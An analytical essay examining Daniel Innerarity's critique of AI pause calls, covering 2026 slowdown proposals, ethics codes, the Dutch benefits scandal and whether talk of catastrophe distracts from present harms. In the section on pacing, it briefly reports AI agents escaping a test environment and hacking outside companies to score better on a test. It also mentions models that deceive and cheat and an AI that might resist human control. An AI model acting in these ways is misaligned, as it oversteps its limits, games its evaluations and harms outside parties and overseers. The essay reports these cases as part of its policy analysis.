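Innerarity still has one compliment for such appeals. He says their main contribution is to make more people aware that something important is at stake. He calls them "performative", a term philosophers use for words that do something by being uttered, as a promise does. On this view, the signatories achieved something by drawing attention and calling for alliances, whether or not anybody paused. In the essay, he repeated a remark by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, that it is good that the letter exists, and added "neither more nor less". The compliment is slightly at odds with his complaint that the alarm is a distraction, because the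 alarm drew the attention he praises.

### From a pause to a speed limit

The idea of slowing down returned in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

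A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on the test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the incident forced the company to pause its own training.

Then in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk, who by then owned one of the competitors, was among those who agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

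In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees with Innerarity that a pause made little sense in 2023, partly because he also thinks the models were less powerful than the alarm implied. He says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time, and he compares studying the dangers of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But Innerarity concluded that the threat was fictional, while Amodei thinks it had not yet arrived. He believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, because current models deceive and cheat well enough to be worth studying.

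By the end of November, Amodei had a legislative outline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants the law to require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies and a limit on how fast AI is used to improve AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh adds that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

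The gap between 14 days and 60 fits what Innerarity said about voluntary restraint. So does Anthropic's earlier move, in February 2026, to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision the Center for AI Safety later criticized. But he missed that a company can refuse to slow down alone and still want a law that makes every company slow down. Such companies face the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Suppose two companies gain 3 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race, while one that races alone gains 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a rule that made both slow down.

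Some of his objections don't apply to a law like this. Nobody is proposing to end a grave threat in six months, because the wait would recur with every new model. Medical research could continue, and hospitals could presumably use a new model while its makers waited to build the next. Delay would do less harm, although the harm adds up if every generation of models has to wait.

His question about where to draw the line still needs an answer. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system, and Sacks thinks this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about fixed thresholds. If the price of computation halves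 every two years, a training run that costs 40 million dollars today will cost 10 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. Legislators can raise the threshold, but they would have to do so repeatedly.

Secrecy is also still a problem. Amodei would give evaluators employee-like access, a much better answer than the signatories offered in 2023, but only at companies that let them in. He admits that compliance in authoritarian states would be hard to verify, and he puts global coordination third among his steps. A national law can take effect without global coordination, and American states have already passed laws on frontier AI. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind the three laws they consider strongest wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The prospects look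 poorer in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

The objection about motives has gained the most strength since 2023. Anthropic is now a leader with shares to sell, unlike the alliance of the losers. Scientific American noted that the company made an earlier call for a pause days after confidentially filing to go public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. But the state lawmakers support the demand too, so it doesn't come only from the companies. And if the danger is real, a law that suits Anthropic may still be worth passing. Suspicion of Anthropic's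 motives is a better reason to keep the company from drafting and policing the law than to have no law.

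## What does he want discussed instead, and does talk of catastrophe crowd it out?

Innerarity wants people to argue less about whether to halt AI and more about which decisions they hand over to it and who is responsible for the results. He thinks talk of catastrophe gets in the way of that discussion. Experiments on public opinion provide evidence against this, and studies of policy documents suggest that legislators neglect his questions for other reasons.

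### Why he finds ethics codes too weak

In his book, Innerarity weighs three responses: a moratorium, codes of ethics, and political critique. He prefers political critique because of his objections to the codes.

He complains that institutions keep publishing codes of conduct with fewer and fewer new ideas. The more emphatically they call for humane technology, he says, the more their codes resemble one another. He knows that companies can use ethics to fend off regulation, but his deeper objection is that these codes treat AI as a neutral instrument whose value depends on how people use it, and so don't address its structure.

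Innerarity gives the example of a search engine that ranks pages transparently and discriminates against nobody. It would meet the usual ethical criteria, yet one private company would still control the public's access to digital information. He thinks this concentration of power calls for a political judgment.

One could reply that it is also unethical for a company to hold so much power, and that the codes are merely incomplete. Innerarity would say that this makes politics a branch of ethics and loses something. In practice he has a point, because a code is meant to make a company behave well, while a court can reduce its power however well it behaves. In August 2024 an American federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, without needing to find that its results were unfair. A year later he ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

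### Who decides when an algorithm decides?

For Innerarity, critique goes beyond appeals for responsible AI and examines the conditions that allow people to act well or prevent them from doing so. The main question is who decides when apparently nobody does.

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A program gives each application a risk score, and officials investigate every family whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the number of fraudsters caught from 500 to 800, but it also raises the number of honest families investigated from 990 to 4,950. Officials therefore investigate 3,960 more honest families to catch 300 more fraudsters, or about 13 families for each additional fraudster.

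The program calculates the scores, but whoever sets the threshold decides whether the trade-off is acceptable. If a contractor sets it while testing the software, no minister has defended the choice and no voter has heard of it.

Innerarity observes that human beings have always wanted mechanical procedures that would make them less dependent on the will of others. A right to a human decision protects self-determination, but human decisions have also caused much domination. An official who has the discretion to be kind can also use it to act on prejudice. Innerarity doesn't conclude that people should make every decision themselves, and he even asks whether it can sometimes be an advantage not to have to decide.

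### The Dutch benefits scandal

Innerarity told UOC that a human official would have spotted the Dutch benefits error at once. He seems to be referring to the childcare benefits scandal, which was much larger than he described and in which people played a bigger part.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In December 2021 the national data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for using nationality in this way and for keeping data on dual nationality that it should have deleted. In May 2018 it still held such data on about 1.4 million people. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International they received no information about why a score was high.

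Other causes had little to do with software. Investigators suspected whole groups of parents because they had used the same childcare agency. The tax authority also read the law so strictly that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay all 10,000 euros she had received. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

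So human officials did see many of these files, and their common sense didn't protect the families. The case undermines what Innerarity said in the interview but supports his broader theory. A person at the end of an automated process is a weak safeguard if she can't see the reasons for its result or can't depart from the rule. He probably knows this, since a section of his chapter on automation is titled "Too many humans in the loop".

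### Control beyond domination and submission

Innerarity devotes one chapter to machines and another to control. In the chapter on machines, according to Urteaga, he calls for a new social contract between people and machines, which requires working out how the two are alike and how they differ. The section titles go from "the rebellion of the machines" and "the human recovery of control" to "beyond control and submission" and a "human-machine ecosystem". In the introduction, Innerarity says he wants to keep the digital world understandable and under human direction, without controlling it so tightly that it stops performing well.

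He told Silverio that machines should take well-structured problems, with plenty of data and little ambiguity, and people should keep those with little data and several possible solutions. The forecasting results of 2026 make that rule less secure. It would be safer to divide the work according to which decisions need someone who can answer for them to the public.

Urteaga reports that in the chapter on control, Innerarity discusses the growing tendency to delegate decisions and the limits and unwanted effects of trying to control what has been delegated. Innerarity then asks under what conditions delegation can itself be a form of control.

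Anyone with a thermostat does this. Someone who sets it to 20 degrees controls the temperature of her house better than someone who feeds a stove by hand, although she no longer decides when to heat. She stays in control as long as she can read the temperature, change the setting and switch the heating off. By contrast, the Dutch officials couldn't even see why the program had flagged a family.

### From questions to rules

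Urteaga, who admires the book, says it offers more questions than categorical answers. Innerarity more or less agrees, writing that philosophers like him are less interested in how to regulate than in the legitimacy of regulation. This is awkward, because he criticises ethics codes for changing so little. A civil servant who reads his introduction will learn to ask who decides, but not what to put in a contract with a software supplier.

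Some of his ideas could become rules fairly easily. He told UOC that he wants to distinguish types of opacity and demand the right level of transparency for each. The book lists three types, which are intentional, objective and emergent. If a company hides how its program works, a law can make it open the program to inspectors. If the program is too complicated for the citizen it affects, experts can examine it on her behalf. And if new behaviour emerges as a system learns, someone has to keep testing it after launch. On the question of who decides, a law could require agencies to name the official who sets the threshold and publish how many honest families they expect to investigate. European law already contains rules of this general kind, so he would contribute mainly by explaining which ones democracy can't do without.

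His remark to UOC that algorithmic decision-making is "unstoppable" makes this harder. Even if he means only that the trend is certain and its form open, he concedes the critic's most useful question, whether an office should use an algorithm at all. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found the result of such thinking in the reports of 18 committees that American states set up to study AI. The committees treated the spread of AI as unavoidable, hardly considered slowing or refusing it, and so reduced regulation to limiting the damage.

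Courts can stop governments from using particular algorithms. In February 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. Innerarity could correctly answer that Dutch authorities went on using other algorithms. But legislators and judges deal with one system at a time, and a family that SyRI would have flagged still gains a great deal from the ruling.

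### Does talk of catastrophe distract the public?

Innerarity writes that apocalyptic scenarios "are distracting us" from the problems AI poses now, and that extreme messages always attract more interest than partial and provisional proposals. The claim about distraction is true only if present harms would receive more attention when people talked less about catastrophe. The amount of attention catastrophe receives doesn't settle this, because talk of it may have increased the total attention people pay to AI. "Us" is also vague, since the public might be distracted when legislators are not, or the reverse.

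Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly in the United States, with the rest in Britain. They read five headlines about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

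The headlines about existential risk made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group considered these harms more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did give Innerarity some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. When they repeated the measurement in the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, the drop disappeared.

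This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about discrimination. But the participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from years of news coverage. They could also rate every danger as serious, because the survey didn't make them choose between dangers. Front-page space and parliamentary time are limited, so distraction could still occur there. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation as open questions.

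### Does it distract legislators?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think talk of catastrophe is already damaging policy. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also mention SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical of the case for existential risk, adds the British summit of 2023 and the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received.

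These examples show that the warnings reached powerful people, but not that other concerns received less attention or money as a result. When von der Leyen gave her speech, the European Union was negotiating a law with many rules about present uses of AI, such as hiring, and it later adopted them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that California's governor vetoed SB 1047 while signing bills against deepfakes. The two sets of concerns are most likely to compete for money, though a donor who wants to prevent extinction wouldn't necessarily have funded research on discrimination instead.

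Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk, so they didn't measure any of this, but their findings support Innerarity on a different point. Almost none of the papers considered what AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, data centres and the companies that own them. The papers usually treated AI as an agent that grows more capable by itself, which is the purely technological view of technology that Innerarity criticises.

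The 18 state reports offer a more direct test. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 61% of them discussed discrimination, while none discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. If talk of catastrophe crowds out other subjects, the ones Innerarity wants discussed should have been common in these reports. Yet only 16% discussed the concentration of power, and only one report (5%) discussed the loss of human agency.

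The committees wrote more about benefits than about risks in every sector, and they listened mainly to industry, government and academics. Of the 35 outsiders who contributed to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry. So in these states, enthusiasm for AI and the choice of experts explain the neglect of his questions better than fear of extinction does. However, the reports predate the alarm of late 2026, and we can learn little from them about Washington or Brussels.

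Other surveys of policy documents have similar findings. MIT's *AI Governance Map* lists the centralisation of power among the risks that the fewest documents cover. A language model classified the roughly 1,000 documents, mostly American, and MIT warns that the model tends to overstate coverage where there is little. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), on AI policy in Africa, describes the concentration of power and the erosion of democratic accountability as less visible than more immediate harms, and the tools for dealing with longer-term risks as largely absent. African governments seem to neglect both Innerarity's concerns and those of his opponents.

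Floridi has the same priorities as Innerarity. In Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati”* (2026), published in November, he says that some fear of AI is good because it is an extremely powerful tool, and that the real fears concern data, the environment and who controls what. He was harsher in an interview that the Brazilian institute IHU republished in December, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), where he also blames interests and greed for the theory of an AI apocalypse. He may be right about some of its promoters, but we can't tell from their motives whether the danger is real. The state reports also suggest that legislators wouldn't start asking who controls what just because the theory was gone.

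### Remedies that serve both

Swoboda and colleagues reply to the distraction argument that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and that rules against current harms may also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not neutral, but their reply is plausible. Outside testers can look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and a company liable for harm has a reason to prevent both small and large accidents. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that the social and political harms of existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, if disinformation destroys trust in public institutions, a government will find it harder to respond to any emergency.

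The overlap has limits. Swoboda and colleagues concede that someone worried about bias may give priority to cleaning the training data, which might do nothing against a system with dangerous goals. A law that covers only models trained with enormous amounts of computation would not have applied to the Dutch risk program, and auditing that program for discrimination would not show how to contain a model that can hack its way out of a test. Legislatures therefore have to find time for both kinds of law.

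### Handing decisions to superintelligence

In November 2026 the leaders of the AI companies began to argue in public about Innerarity's subject. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, both argued for keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek, Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

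Innerarity would probably accept the distinction and then ask who draws it. The Dutch program's task was only to sort applications by risk, yet it helped determine how a state treated its citizens. A government could delegate a thousand such tasks, each for a good reason, without deciding to be governed by machines. This is a danger even if every system does what its operators want, and research on keeping AI obedient doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide whom the AI obeys.

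But he needs that research too. Delegation is a form of control only while people can take the decision back. They can always do this with a thermostat, but an AI system might resist. Anthropic says it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. One of the main things people who fear a catastrophe want to find out is whether such training will still work on systems far more capable than today's.
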